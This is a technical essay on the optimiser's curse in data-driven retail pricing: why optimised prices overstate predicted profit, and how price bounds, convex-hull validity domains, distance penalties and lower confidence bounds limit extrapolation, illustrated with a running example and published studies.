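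Three equally good options are the worst case, since even a careful analyst can't tell them apart. When the options differ, the analyst picks the best one more often, and its estimate is unbiased. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original figures for this case, which were too low because of a simulation error. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the analyst picks the best one 92 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.21.

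The selection of errors is close to its worst near the peak of a profit curve, where true profits are nearly equal and the model's errors largely determine which price the optimiser chooses. In the running example, every price from 1.80 to 2.20 earns between 96 and 100, so an optimiser searching that interval can't lose more than 4 a week by choosing badly. The predicted profit may be far too high even though the decision is almost as good as possible. Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer’s curse* that the curse is an inflated estimate of what the decision is worth, and that the decision itself need not be bad. The inflated estimate still matters to a retailer deciding whether to change a price at all. If changing the labels and annoying regular customers costs 5 a week, a retailer who acts on a predicted gain of 9 loses money when the real gain is 1.

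The examples above assume independent errors, but a demand model's errors are far from independent. If a fitted curve is too high at 2.10, it is almost certainly too high at 2.11. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of correlation with two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. With independent errors, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the analyst then chooses an option with an inflated estimate. With perfectly correlated errors, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average disappointment is zero. Negative correlation makes the average disappointment larger than it is with independent errors.

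Errors at nearby prices tend to be similar, so searching in steps of 0.01 instead of 0.10 adds many candidate prices but few independent errors. A linear fit still has some negative correlation between errors on opposite sides of the average price, here 1.50, because the line pivots around that point. If the slope is too shallow, the model overestimates sales above 1.50 and underestimates them below it. The errors above 1.50 share a sign but differ in size, so the optimiser can still favour prices with larger overestimates.

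### Distance from the data and the size of the margin

The size of the error depends on how far the price lies from the data. For the linear fit in the running example, the standard error of predicted sales at price p is

√(1.5² + 26² · (p − 1.5)²).

The 1.5 is the uncertainty in average sales, which is the weekly scatter of 15 units divided by the square root of 100 weeks. The second term is the uncertainty in the slope multiplied by the distance from the average price. The standard error of predicted profit is the standard error of predicted sales multiplied by the margin p − 1.

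| Price | Standard error of predicted units | Margin | Standard error of predicted profit | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 13.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.20 | 7.9 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 36 |
| 1.50 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 75 |
| 1.60 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 1.8 | 84 |
| 2.00 | 13.1 | 1.00 | 13.1 | 100 |
| 2.50 | 26.0 | 1.50 | 39.0 | 75 |
| 3.00 | 39.0 | 2.00 | 78.0 | 0 |

Inside the observed range, the errors are too small to matter much. A price of 1.60 earns 9 more than 1.50, and errors of one or two units of profit will rarely reverse that. At 2.50, outside the range, the standard error of predicted profit is 39, more than the 25 by which that price falls short of the best one. A bad price can have the highest predicted profit through error alone only where errors are large, so the optimiser tends to choose prices away from the data.

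Maximising predicted profit favours overestimates of sales at high prices, because the margin multiplies any error in units. Predicted sales are equally uncertain at 1.00 and 2.00, which are the same distance from the average price. But at 1.00 the shop makes nothing on each unit, so an error in units has no effect on predicted profit. Overestimating sales by 100 units adds 20 to predicted profit at a price of 1.20 and 150 at a price of 2.50.

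These standard errors also assume that demand is a straight line. Not knowing the true shape of the demand curve adds uncertainty above 1.60 but hardly any between 1.40 and 1.60, where the smooth curves give similar predictions.

With a linear model, a fitted slope that is too shallow does more harm than one that is too steep. If the slope is too shallow, the optimiser raises the price, and the slope error is multiplied by a longer distance from the data and a larger margin. If it is too steep, the optimiser moves the price back towards the data, where the same error has less effect. The asymmetry is mild at one standard error but severe at two. With a slope of −48, the proposed price is 2.81, and the shop earns 34 instead of the predicted 158. With a slope of −152, the proposed price is 1.74, and the shop earns 93 instead of the predicted 84. About one history in forty would give a slope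 of −48 or shallower.

*Post-estimation Adjustments in Data-driven Decision-making with Applications in Pricing* (Albert, Biggs and colleagues, 2025) analyses this asymmetry in general. In the simplest case, a seller maximises revenue, knows the intercept a of the demand line a − θp, and has to estimate the price sensitivity θ. Given an estimate θ̂, the seller charges a/(2θ̂). If θ̂ is half the true value, the seller charges twice the best price and sells nothing. If θ̂ is 50 per cent too high, revenue falls by only 11 per cent. With an unbiased estimate, the seller therefore loses more revenue from underestimates than from overestimates, and Albert and colleagues show that raising the estimate slightly before optimising increases revenue on average.

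Standard statistical practice often adjusts estimates in the opposite direction. Ridge regression and the lasso, which stabilise noisy regressions, shrink estimated coefficients towards zero, and Albert and colleagues contrast them with their own adjustment. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes the same hazard outside pricing: shrinkage distorts estimates most where data are scarce, and optimising over the distorted estimates can produce spurious predicted improvements. A retailer who shrinks the slope in the running example by a fifth, from −100 to −80, would set a price of 2.19 and expect a profit of 113, but earn 96. Shrinking positive cross-price effects can be much safer, because the model then predicts a larger loss of sales when every price rises at once.

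The optimiser lowers the price when the size of the fitted elasticity exceeds p/(p − c), which is 3 at a price of 1.50. Suppose the shop had charged low prices only during short promotions, when customers stocked up, and the fitted slope was therefore −500 instead of −100. The estimated elasticity at 1.50 would be −5, so the optimiser would choose 1.40 and predict a profit of 80. As an everyday price, 1.40 would earn 64, which is 11 less than the shop already makes.

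High margins also favour cuts, because they lower the threshold. If the unit cost is 30 per cent of the price, the optimiser proposes a cut whenever the estimated elasticity is stronger than about −1.4, and most individual groceries have elasticities stronger than that. A list of allowed prices can also favour cuts, because when the current price is the highest on the list, the optimiser can only keep or lower it. Cuts are limited by the unit cost, below which every sale loses money, but price rises have no limit unless the model's demand curve falls fast enough to provide one.

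### Many products at once

With a single product, luck can hide the curse. In the pair of linear fits above, one of the two retailers earned more than the model predicted. If a shop has fifty such products with independent histories, some will beat their forecasts, but total realised profit will almost certainly fall short of the total prediction, by an average of about 9 a week per product. Adding products together cancels random errors but not a bias that has the same sign for every product. Gelman describes the same effect in a decision tree with many separate choices between two options, where taking the better-looking option at every branch and then averaging the estimates overstates the value of the whole tree.

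Cross-price effects make the problem worse. When the model for each beer includes the prices of all fifty beers, changing one price alters fifty sales predictions, and each change contains an estimation error. The optimiser can search for combinations of prices at which these errors add up to a higher predicted profit.

Ito and Fujimaki measured this in a simulation. They generated sales from a known formula with three terms for the price of every product, drew past prices at random from five values between 0.80 and 1.00, and set the unit cost at 0.70. They then fitted a regression with the same terms to 1,000 simulated observations and optimised prices over the same five values. With fifty products, they had to estimate 151 coefficients for each product's sales equation, 7,550 in total. The noise in sales was about 20 per cent of the typical sales level.

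Predicted profit exceeded the true maximum by a margin that grew in proportion to the number of products, and with fifty products the margin was over 15 per cent. The gap widened with more noise and narrowed with more data. The regression had the correct terms and the history contained every candidate price many times, so the overestimate came from estimation error and maximisation, not from a wrong functional form or unfamiliar prices.

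Realised profit, meanwhile, stayed close to the true maximum, but this was easy to achieve in the simulation. With fifty products, expected sales of each were about 200 units, while the price coefficients were mostly between −2 and 2. Raising a product's price from 0.80 to 1.00 would typically change its sales by less than one unit and triple its margin. The highest price was therefore best for practically every product, so an optimiser could find nearly optimal prices despite large errors in its estimates. Shoppers in a real supermarket respond far more strongly to price, so the same errors could cost a real shop more.

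Ito and Fujimaki define one ratio for predicted profit and another for realised profit, each relative to the true maximum, but they swap the two when discussing the results. By their own inequality, realised profit cannot exceed the true maximum, so a ratio of 1.15 must refer to predicted profit.

The predicted gains for the fifty Tokyo beers, 33.2 per cent from the full model and 19.1 per cent from the sparser one, fit the same pattern. Ito and Fujimaki's deductions for overestimation were 35 per cent for the full model and 10 per cent for the sparser one. Both models had average prediction errors of about 20 per cent, so comparing their accuracy would not have shown that the full model overstated the gain much more.

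They took these figures from simulated cases with fifty and ten products, and for fifty products they say in the text only that the overestimate was "over 15%". Deducting 15 per cent would leave the full model with a predicted gain of about 16 per cent, so the conclusion that its prices might lose money depends heavily on the larger figure. Ito and colleagues later developed more systematic corrections for the overestimate.

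The optimiser's proposed price cuts were also generally larger than its increases. It cut the prices of 18 beers by 5 to 31 per cent and raised 21 others by at most 13 per cent, more than half of them by only one or two per cent. Ito and Fujimaki had assumed that each beer cost the shop 30 per cent of its highest past price, which left room for large cuts. They had also capped each price at that maximum, and many beers were already close to it.

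Some of the predicted sales are hard to believe. Eleven beers kept their prices while 18 rivals became cheaper, which should have drawn some customers away from those eleven. The model instead predicted higher sales for all of them, including a rise of 85 per cent for cans of Budweiser. Noisy cross-price estimates could explain this, and so could the baseline, because Ito and Fujimaki compared the predicted profit with the profit recorded in that week. If the model forecast a busier week than the shop had, the difference would count as a gain from better prices, even for beers whose prices never changed.

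None of these overestimates required a price outside a beer's observed range, though most of the combinations of prices were new. The supermarket never tested the proposed prices, so even the corrected gain of 8.2 per cent may be too high.

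## Restricting the search to prices the data support

A retailer can prevent the worst extrapolations without changing the demand model by letting the optimiser choose only prices that resemble past ones. Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, use the term *validity domain* for a constraint that keeps an optimiser close to the data behind its model, while other researchers use *trust region*. Some of these constraints set a highest and lowest price for each product, and others restrict combinations of prices across all products in more complicated ways. None can raise predicted profit, because they only remove options from the optimiser. Whether they raise realised profit depends on where the profitable prices lie relative to the constraint.

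### Bounds on each price

The simplest validity domain gives each product j a lower and an upper bound,

lⱼ ≤ pⱼ ≤ uⱼ,

which are usually the lowest and highest prices in its history. In the running example the upper bound is 1.60. The linear, exponential, double-log and tree models all favour a higher price, so with any of them the optimiser stops at 1.60. The shop then earns 84 a week, compared with 75 now and 100 at the best price. If the retailer allows another 0.10, all four models lead to 1.70, where the shop earns 91. The next table gives realised weekly profit for several upper bounds.

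| Highest allowed price | Linear | Exponential | Double-log | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 1.70 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| 2.00 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.40 | 100 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 3.00 | 100 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

If the bound is 2.00 or less, the functional form makes no difference. But the model then determines only the direction of the price change, and whoever sets the bound decides its size.

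Raising the price from 1.60 to 1.70 adds 7 a week if demand continues along the fitted line. If a neighbouring shop charges 1.65 and all the customers go there, the increase costs 84 a week. On those figures, a retailer who puts the chance of losing the customers above about one in thirteen should stay at 1.60.

Many retailers limit the size of the change instead,

|pⱼ − pⱼ⁰| ≤ δ · pⱼ⁰,

where pⱼ⁰ is the current price and δ is, for example, 0.10, the limit in Montgomery's orange juice study. From 1.50, this allows a price of 1.65, which earns 88. A limit like this depends on the current price and not on the sales history, so it doesn't always keep the optimiser inside the observed range. If the shop were already charging 1.60, it would allow 1.76. It also offers little protection if the retailer applies it again and again with the same model. An optimiser using the double-log curve would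 raise the price by ten per cent at every review, pass 2.00 at the fourth and reach a cap of 3.00 at the eighth, unless the retailer refitted the model to new sales in between.

### Estimating the bounds

A retailer who distrusts the most extreme past prices can set bounds at quantiles, for example to contain the middle 90 per cent of past prices. *Estimating profitable price bounds for prescriptive price optimization* (Inokuma, Ikeda and Takano, 2025) compares quantile bounds with two methods that use the demand model.

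Their first method is a *bootstrap*. The analyst draws weeks at random from the record, with replacement, until the sample is as long as the original record, then refits the model and finds the optimal prices. After a hundred repetitions, each product has a hundred optimal prices, with an average p̄ⱼ and a standard deviation sⱼ. The bounds are

lⱼ = p̄ⱼ − κ · sⱼ and uⱼ = p̄ⱼ + κ · sⱼ,

where a larger κ gives a wider interval. A fixed minimum and maximum price cut the interval off if it extends too far.

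The second method sets the price bounds by *cross-validation*. The analyst splits the record into several parts, fits a model to all but one, and optimises prices within trial bounds. A second model, fitted to the part left out, then estimates the revenue at those prices. The analyst repeats this for each part, and a search routine adjusts the bounds to maximise the average estimate, subject to a limit on their total width.

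When the demand model fits poorly, bootstrap bounds widen because the optimal price varies more from one sample to the next. Cross-validated bounds instead narrow, because prices optimised on one part of the data do badly on another. The bootstrap is therefore poor protection against extrapolation, since it allows the widest range of prices where the model is least reliable.

Bootstrap bounds also may not contain any of the observed prices. For the linear model in the running example, the optimal price has a standard deviation of about 0.20 around 2.00. With κ at 1.645, the bounds would run from roughly 1.7 to 2.3 and exclude every price the shop has charged. They would also rarely change the optimiser's choice, because the interval is centred near the price it would choose without them.

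Inokuma and colleagues tested the methods on simulated sales of five or ten products. With five products and 1,000 observations, both of their methods earned more revenue than quantile bounds of similar width. With ten products, 300 observations and noise of at least half the typical sales level, quantile bounds did better, and narrower bounds did better still. Inokuma and colleagues conclude that quantile bounds, the simpler method, may be more useful when there are many products and the data are noisy, as is usual in a supermarket.

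Their simulation tests estimation error more than extrapolation. True demand was linear, as the model assumed, and the widest allowed range extended only three standard deviations either side of the average past price. Cross-validation would not have detected a wrong functional form, because the models used to choose and evaluate the prices share the same form. In the running example, if a double-log curve fitted to one half of the weeks led to the cap of 3.00 being chosen, evaluating that price with a double-log curve fitted to the other half would usually support the choice.

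### Business rules at an online retailer

Retailers also restrict prices for commercial reasons. A *price ladder* is a list of permitted prices, such as those ending in 9. A gap rule limits the difference between the prices of related products, for example by keeping a premium brand 0.50 to 1.50 above the store brand. A ladder reduces the number of options, but it keeps the optimiser near the data only if the shop has charged those prices before. Gap rules can do more to keep it there, because they rule out combinations of prices.

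*Analytics for an Online Retailer* (Ferreira, Lee and Simchi-Levi, 2016) describes a price optimiser with published limits, deployed at Rue La La, an American website that sells discounted designer goods in events lasting a few days. Most of the styles it priced had never been on sale there before, so they had no historical price ranges of their own. The model, an average of 100 regression trees for each department, predicted their demand from the sales of earlier styles. The optimiser maximised revenue because the company had already bought the stock.

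The lower bound for each style was the price p₀ that the company would otherwise have charged, so the optimiser could only raise prices. The upper bound was

min{ (1 − m) · R, max(p₀ + 15, 1.15 · p₀) },

where R is the manufacturer's suggested price in dollars and m is the smallest discount the company allowed in that department. The optimiser chose from a ladder of prices five dollars apart, ending in 4.90 or 9.90. These limits protected Rue La La's reputation for low prices. Ferreira and colleagues add that they helped to avoid extrapolation, a known weakness of regression trees.

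From January to May 2014, the company accepted the proposed price increases for about half of roughly 6,000 styles and kept the usual prices for the rest. The higher prices raised revenue by an estimated 9.7 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 2.3 to 17.8 per cent. The assignment was not random, although Ferreira and colleagues tried to balance the two groups on price, discount and predicted sales.

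The exception was the cheapest fifth of the price categories, where revenue fell by an estimated 3.4 per cent, though the interval included a gain. The share of stock sold there clearly fell. The formula allowed these styles the largest percentage increases, because adding 15 dollars raises the price of a 30-dollar style by half but that of a 100-dollar style by 15 per cent. Rue La La later cut the maximum increase to five dollars for styles under 50 dollars.

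This is evidence that an optimiser with tight limits can make money, but not that the limits were responsible, since the company never tested looser ones. Low stock also made the price increases safer than they would be in a supermarket. The site held fewer than ten units of an average item in each size. When only one unit is left, a price increase that cuts the number of willing buyers from ten to two doesn't reduce sales.

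### Familiar prices in unfamiliar combinations

Bounding each price separately still allows combinations of prices that are missing from the data. Suppose a shop has always charged the same price for two lagers, A and B, and has varied that price between 1.40 and 1.60. Setting A at 1.60 and B at 1.40 keeps both prices within their bounds, but the shop has never sold one lager for more than the other.

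If a retailer has always sold two lagers, A and B, at the same price, its records don't show what would happen if the prices differed. Suppose one model predicts that A loses 150 units for each 1.00 increase in its own price and gains 50 for each 1.00 increase in B's, while a second model predicts a loss of 300 and a gain of 200. Both predict a net loss of 100 units when both prices rise by 1.00, so they fit the past equally well. If A sells 150 units when both lagers cost 1.50, the first model predicts that it will sell 130 with A at 1.60 and B at 1.40, and the second predicts 100. More weeks with equal prices would not help the retailer choose between the models.

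The *convex hull* of past price lists excludes this combination. It is the set of all weighted averages of the lists in the record,

p = Σ λᵢ p⁽ⁱ⁾, with Σ λᵢ = 1 and every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where p⁽ⁱ⁾ is the whole price list in week i. For a single product, the hull is the observed price range. For the two lagers, the bounds describe a square, and the hull is the diagonal on which the prices are equal.

Suppose that in one week the shop discounted A to 1.40 and left B at 1.60. The hull grows from the diagonal to a triangle containing every list within the bounds on which A costs no more than B. It now includes A at 1.50 with B at 1.60, which is the average of the promotion and a week when both cost 1.60. A manager could have written the same restriction as a gap rule. In general, if every past list satisfies a linear rule, such as a large pack costing more than a small one, every list in the hull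 satisfies it too. With many products, the hull enforces such rules even when nobody has written them down.

Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, tested the hull on a problem with a known answer. They looked for the cheapest food-aid basket that met nutritional needs and was palatable enough to eat. A simulator scored the palatability of 121,589 baskets made from 25 foods, on a scale from 0 to 1. They fitted several models to these scores and used each to choose baskets under 100 different sets of costs. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted palatability.

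| Model | Withheld baskets | Chosen baskets, no hull | Chosen baskets, hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.046 | 0.256 | 0.042 |
| Decision tree | 0.014 | 0.273 | 0.059 |
| Boosted trees | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.001 |

Boosted trees were far more accurate than linear regression on withheld baskets, but the two models were about equally wrong on the baskets chosen without a hull. An error of 0.25 means that predictions typically miss by half the palatability scale. Adding the hull removed most of the excess error but slowed optimisation, which went from half a second to a minute for boosted trees.

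The hull can also cover conditions such as the season, which Maragno and colleagues generally recommend. If the shop charged 1.60 only in December, charging 1.60 in July would fall inside a hull of prices alone but outside a hull of prices and months. The calendar year can't be included in the same way, because next year is always outside the recorded data.

### Clusters, margins and outlier detectors

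A hull can include large areas on the strength of very few observations. In the lager example, a single promotional week added half the square. Maragno and colleagues suggest sorting the data into clusters, each with its own hull. The optimiser may choose a point from any of these hulls but not from the gaps between them. For the two lagers, the promotional week could form its own cluster, so the optimiser could choose only from the diagonal and one extra point. In the food-aid problem, dividing the data into 50 clusters raised the cost of the chosen baskets by less than 0.25 per cent on average and cut computing time by 89 per cent, because the optimiser could work on the clusters in parallel.

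A hull can also be too strict. The enlarged hull allows a margin of ε around it,

p + s = Σ λᵢ p⁽ⁱ⁾, with ‖s‖ ≤ ε,

where s is the difference between the proposed list and some list in the hull. In the running example, a margin of 0.10 allows a price of 1.70. With several products, the effect depends on how the analyst measures the size of s. If ε limits each price separately, a margin of 0.10 allows A at 1.60 and B at 1.40, starting from 1.50 for both, and the unfamiliar combination is back. If ε limits the sum of the price differences, that list remains excluded.

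In the food-aid problem, larger margins gave cheaper baskets, and the baskets' true palatability stayed near the required level for margins below about 0.25. The model was therefore still usable a short distance outside the hull, but a retailer has no simulator to find that distance.

Other validity domains use methods for detecting outliers. Zhu and Burer describe one by Schweidtmann and colleagues (2022), based on a *one-class support vector machine*, which accepts a price list if

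Σ αᵢ · exp(−γ ‖p⁽ⁱ⁾ − p‖²) + b ≥ 0.

Each term is large when the proposed price list is close to past list i. Fitting the detector determines the weights αᵢ and the threshold b. The accepted region can bend around gaps in the data or split into separate pieces. This flexibility makes the optimisation harder, and Schweidtmann and colleagues used a specialised solver.

Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, used an *isolation forest*. Each tree splits the data repeatedly until each point is alone. An unusual point is isolated after only a few splits. According to Zhu and Burer, the method rejects a price list if any tree isolates it within a set number of splits.

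According to Zhu and Burer, Shi and colleagues found the forest generally the most accurate of six validity domains. Zhu and Burer's own results were less favourable. With evenly spread data, the forest's median prediction error was lower than the hull's on three of seven test functions and higher on the other four. Building the optimisation problem took about 40 seconds with the forest and about a second with the hull.

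### The joint hull of prices and sales

All the domains so far check whether a price list is familiar, but not whether the model's prediction agrees with past sales. Zhu and Burer's own proposal checks both by taking the hull in the joint space of prices and sales:

(p, D(p)) = Σ λᵢ (p⁽ⁱ⁾, d⁽ⁱ⁾),

where d⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list of units sold in week i. The same weights have to reproduce both the proposed prices and the predicted sales. In the full version, the hull also includes the objective, such as profit. Predicted profit then can't exceed the highest profit in any past week, since a weighted average can't exceed its largest term.

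Zhu and Burer illustrate the idea by minimising the curve (x − 1.75)² using only a straight line fitted to four points, at x = 1.00, 1.75, 2.25 and 3.00. The line slopes upwards, so with the ordinary hull the optimiser returns the lowest allowed x, 1.00. The line predicts 0.09 there, but the observed value is 0.56. The joint hull excludes this solution because no weighted average of the data points gives such a low value at x = 1.00. With the joint hull, the optimiser returns about 1.37, which is closer to the true minimum at 1.75.

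In 37,800 simulated experiments on seven test functions, Zhu and Burer measured the gap between the predicted and true values at the chosen point. The joint hull had the lowest median error for six of the seven functions when the data were evenly spread, and for all seven when the data lay close to the true optimum. It beat the ordinary hull in just over 60 per cent of experiments. Noise in the data affected it slightly more than it affected the other domains. This matters for weekly sales, because a week when sales are unusually high by chance stretches the hull upwards.

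In Zhu and Burer's two-product pricing test, better predictions did not always lead to better decisions. The cheaper product could cost between 6.50 and 9.50 and the more expensive one between 7.50 and 10.50, with a gap of 0.50 to 1.50. Total sales could not exceed 1.8 million units. True demand had constant elasticities, and Zhu and Burer fitted quadratic curves to noise-free data at 1,000 price pairs spread evenly over the permitted ranges. The table gives median errors relative to those under simple bounds.

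| Validity domain | Error in predicted sales | Error in optimal revenue | Error in chosen prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hull | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Isolation forest | 0.67 | 3.81 | 4.97 |
| Joint hull | 0.16 | 10.81 | 16.92 |

The joint hull cut the prediction error to about a sixth but moved the chosen prices about 17 times as far from the best ones. The best price for the cheaper product is 9.50, the highest allowed. At that price, according to the demand formulas, it sells only about 24,000 units, and customers switch to the more expensive product, which sells about 1.7 million. A joint hull is thin near the edge of the data, so a small prediction error there can put a point outside it. This probably pushed the optimiser away from the edge, where the best prices were.

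Zhu and Burer still consider the joint hull better overall, because its prices came much closer to respecting the limit on total sales. Their argument is strong when a company can't supply more than a fixed amount, but a supermarket that can reorder stock has less reason to accept worse prices in exchange for a more accurate forecast. The published errors are also only ratios, so the loss in money could be small if the prices chosen under simple bounds were almost perfect.

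Adding a margin of five or ten per cent of the price region's diameter to the joint hull produced practically the same errors as using simple bounds.

### Avocado prices in eight regions

Zhu and Burer also applied these domains to real sales data, using an example from the software company Gurobi Optimization. An importer has 30 million avocados to divide among eight American regions in an off-peak week of 2023 and sets a price in each region. Transport costs 10 to 50 cents per avocado, depending on the region, and each unsold avocado costs another 10 cents. A boosted-tree model, trained on weekly sales from 2015 to 2022, predicts demand from price, region, season and year. The average price in those data was $1.14.

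| Restriction on prices | Predicted weekly profit |
|---|---|
| Cap of $2.00 only | $45.84 million |
| Bounds for each region | $39.51 million |
| Hull | $38.02 million |
| Isolation forest | $34.37 million |
| Joint hull | $32.54 million |

With only the cap, the optimiser set the price at the $2.00 limit in seven of the eight regions, 75 per cent above the average price. Boosted trees predict constant demand above their highest price split, so raising the price further increased predicted profit. Zhu and Burer describe these prices as visually far from the observed data. Bounds for each region brought the prices back towards the data and reduced predicted profit by $6.33 million. The hull reduced it by another $1.49 million, and replacing the hull with the joint hull reduced it by a further $5.48 million.

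Nobody charged any of these prices, so we can't tell which restriction would have earned the most. Each domain lies inside the one before, so predicted profit could only fall or stay the same from the cap to the bounds, the hull and the joint hull, and its fall isn't evidence about which would earn more. Zhu and Burer expect the joint hull's predictions to be the most reliable, but their two-product test suggests that its prices may be too cautious.

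They also compare the joint hull's $32.54 million with average revenue of $31.10 million in a past off-peak week, an increase of 4.6 per cent, and consider the result in line with the record. But the $32.54 million is profit after transport and waste, not revenue. In an average off-peak week, the regions bought 28.6 million avocados. Transporting them would have cost at least $2.9 million at the model's lowest rate, leaving a profit of at most $28.2 million, so the predicted increase in profit is at least 15 per cent. Some of that increase may come from market growth, since the average covers eight years and the forecast is for the following year.

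The restrictions don't address that extrapolation in time, because they apply to prices, and in the joint hull to sales, but not to the year. They may also be stricter than necessary. In this model, demand in each region depends on the price there, not on prices elsewhere. A new combination of familiar regional prices therefore doesn't require the model to extrapolate in price, but the hull can still exclude it.

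### Hulls with many products

The main objection to the convex hull is that it excludes almost everything when there are many prices. Zhu and Burer cite Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), who argue that with a hundred or more variables, a new observation almost never falls inside the hull of existing observations. Models that predict well in such problems must therefore be extrapolating, so a hull may be needlessly strict.

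The more products there are, the more likely a new price list is to include a price outside its past range. If fifty prices vary independently and continuously, and the record covers 100 weeks, each price has a 2 in 101 chance of setting a new high or low in the next week. The chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent, so even limiting each price to its own past range would reject most new lists. The convex hull of past price lists lies inside those limits and would reject more.

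The problem is worse for products with only a regular price and a promotional price. Each past price list is then a corner of a box, and no corner is a weighted average of other corners, so an optimiser restricted to the hull and to those two prices can only repeat past lists. If intermediate prices are allowed, the hull also contains some odd lists. For example, averaging a week with one beer on promotion and a week with another on promotion gives both beers half their usual discount, which the shop may never have tried.

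Accurate predictions outside the hull are weaker evidence for a price optimiser than for an ordinary forecaster. A forecaster's new cases usually come from the same source as the old ones, so the model's errors on them are often similar to its errors on withheld data. An optimiser tends to choose points where the model's predictions are too optimistic. In the 25-variable food-aid problem, models that predicted withheld baskets well made large errors on baskets chosen without a hull. In a 20-variable test, Zhu and Burer found that the hull cut the median prediction error to 9 per cent of its level under bounds, and the joint hull cut it to 1 per cent. Neither test used retail prices or as many as fifty products.

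A retailer can reduce the number of dimensions by using a separate hull for each product's demand equation, covering only the prices in that equation. Ito and Fujimaki's sparser model used about ten prices for each beer, so each hull would have about ten dimensions instead of fifty. This still prevents unfamiliar combinations of the prices that affect a given beer, while letting the prices of unrelated products vary freely. The approach depends on the model having identified the right prices for each beer.

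A strict domain can also leave the optimiser with no permitted price. If the unit cost in the running example rose to 1.50 and the retailer required a price at least 20 per cent above cost, the lowest acceptable price would be 1.80, which is above the highest past price of 1.60. A hull can conflict with a constraint learned from data in a similar way. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) keeps the hull constraint, replaces the learned constraint with a penalty for violating it, and recomputes the hull from the data used in each round of learning. In the pricing example, the cost is certain and the hull is only a precaution, so it makes more sense to relax the hull.

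## Penalties, lower bounds and worst-case pricing

A hard upper limit of 1.70 forbids a price of 1.71, whatever profit the model predicts. A retailer can instead allow every price and change the optimiser's objective so that prices far from those in the data need a larger predicted gain to be chosen.

### A penalty for distance

The simplest change subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance from the average past price. In the running example the optimiser then maximises

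(p − 1) · D(p) − λ(p − 1.5)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 50, a price of 2.00 must have a predicted profit at least 12.5 a week higher than 1.50 to be worth choosing over it. The next table shows the price that each demand model leads to, with realised weekly profit in brackets and a cap of 3.00 on the price.

| λ | Linear | Exponential | Double-log | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
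| 0 | 2.00 (100) | 2.50 (75) | 3.00 (0) | 3.00 (0) |
| 10 | 1.95 (100) | 2.25 (94) | 2.87 (24) | 3.00 (0) |
| 50 | 1.83 (97) | 1.93 (100) | 2.04 (100) | 2.90 (19) |
| 200 | 1.67 (89) | 1.68 (90) | 1.70 (91) | 1.85 (98) |

With the double-log curve, λ = 50 is almost perfect because the penalty cancels the curve's error at a price of 2.00. The curve overestimates weekly profit by exactly 100 · (p − 1)/p · (p − 1.5)², which equals 50 · (p − 1.5)² at that price. The same calculation gives a λ of about 30 for the exponential curve and 160 for the tree. But the calculation requires knowing the true demand curve, and an analyst who knew it wouldn't need a penalty.

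Sales data from prices between 1.40 and 1.60 cannot determine the right λ. The penalty does not change the fitted demand curve, so every value of λ fits the data equally well. Testing on withheld weeks doesn't help either, because their prices are within 0.10 of the average, where a penalty with λ = 50 never exceeds 0.5 a week. As in *Pricing Decisions Under Demand Uncertainty*, such data may not even determine the functional form of the demand curve, and the best λ depends on more than the functional form.

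The shape of the penalty also affects whether the price moves at all. A squared distance is almost flat near 1.50, so the optimiser always moves the price at least slightly in the direction of higher predicted profit, and λ determines how far. A penalty proportional to the distance itself can keep the price at 1.50. On all three smooth curves, predicted profit at 1.50 rises at a rate of 100 per 1.00 of price, so the optimiser would stay there if the proportional penalty rose faster than that. This may suit a retailer that finds any price change a nuisance, but here it would cost the shop 25 a week.

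### Lower confidence bounds

Distance is only a rough measure of how little the data reveal about a price. A *lower confidence bound* uses the model's own standard error instead. The optimiser maximises

(p − 1) · (D̂(p) − κ · se(p)),

where D̂(p) is the fitted demand, se(p) is the standard error of predicted sales, and κ is the number of standard errors to subtract. In the running example, if the linear fit happens to match true demand, κ = 1 gives a price of about 1.85 and κ = 2 a price of about 1.75.

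Above 1.50, subtracting κ standard errors is nearly the same as making the fitted line steeper by 26κ, where 26 is the standard error of its slope. With κ = 1, the optimiser in effect uses a slope of −126 instead of −100. Albert and colleagues recommend a small increase in estimated price sensitivity, which has a similar effect.

The fitted slope varies from one sales history to another, and the bound helps most when the slope is too shallow. The table gives realised weekly profit for five possible fits.

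| Fitted slope | No bound | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −48 | 34 | 93 | 100 |
| −74 | 93 | 100 | 98 |
| −100 | 100 | 98 | 94 |
| −126 | 98 | 93 | 89 |
| −152 | 93 | 89 | 86 |

Average profit, weighting each slope by its probability, is about 94 without a bound, 96 with κ = 1 and 93 with κ = 2. Subtracting one standard error raises the average in this example because it prevents large losses in a few histories and reduces profit only slightly in the rest. With two standard errors, the profit given up slightly exceeds the losses prevented.

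All of this assumes that demand is a straight line. The standard error measures only sampling noise, not the error from a wrong functional form. For the double-log curve, the standard error of the elasticity is 0.26, so κ = 2 lowers the estimate from −1 to −1.52. The best price on that lower curve is 2.92, where the shop earns 15. With κ = 1, the optimiser still sets the price at the cap of 3.00, and the shop earns nothing.

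More data at the same prices makes this worse, because the bound moves closer to the fitted curve, which is wrong. With 400 weeks of data, the standard error of the elasticity halves to 0.13, and even κ = 2 leads to the cap.

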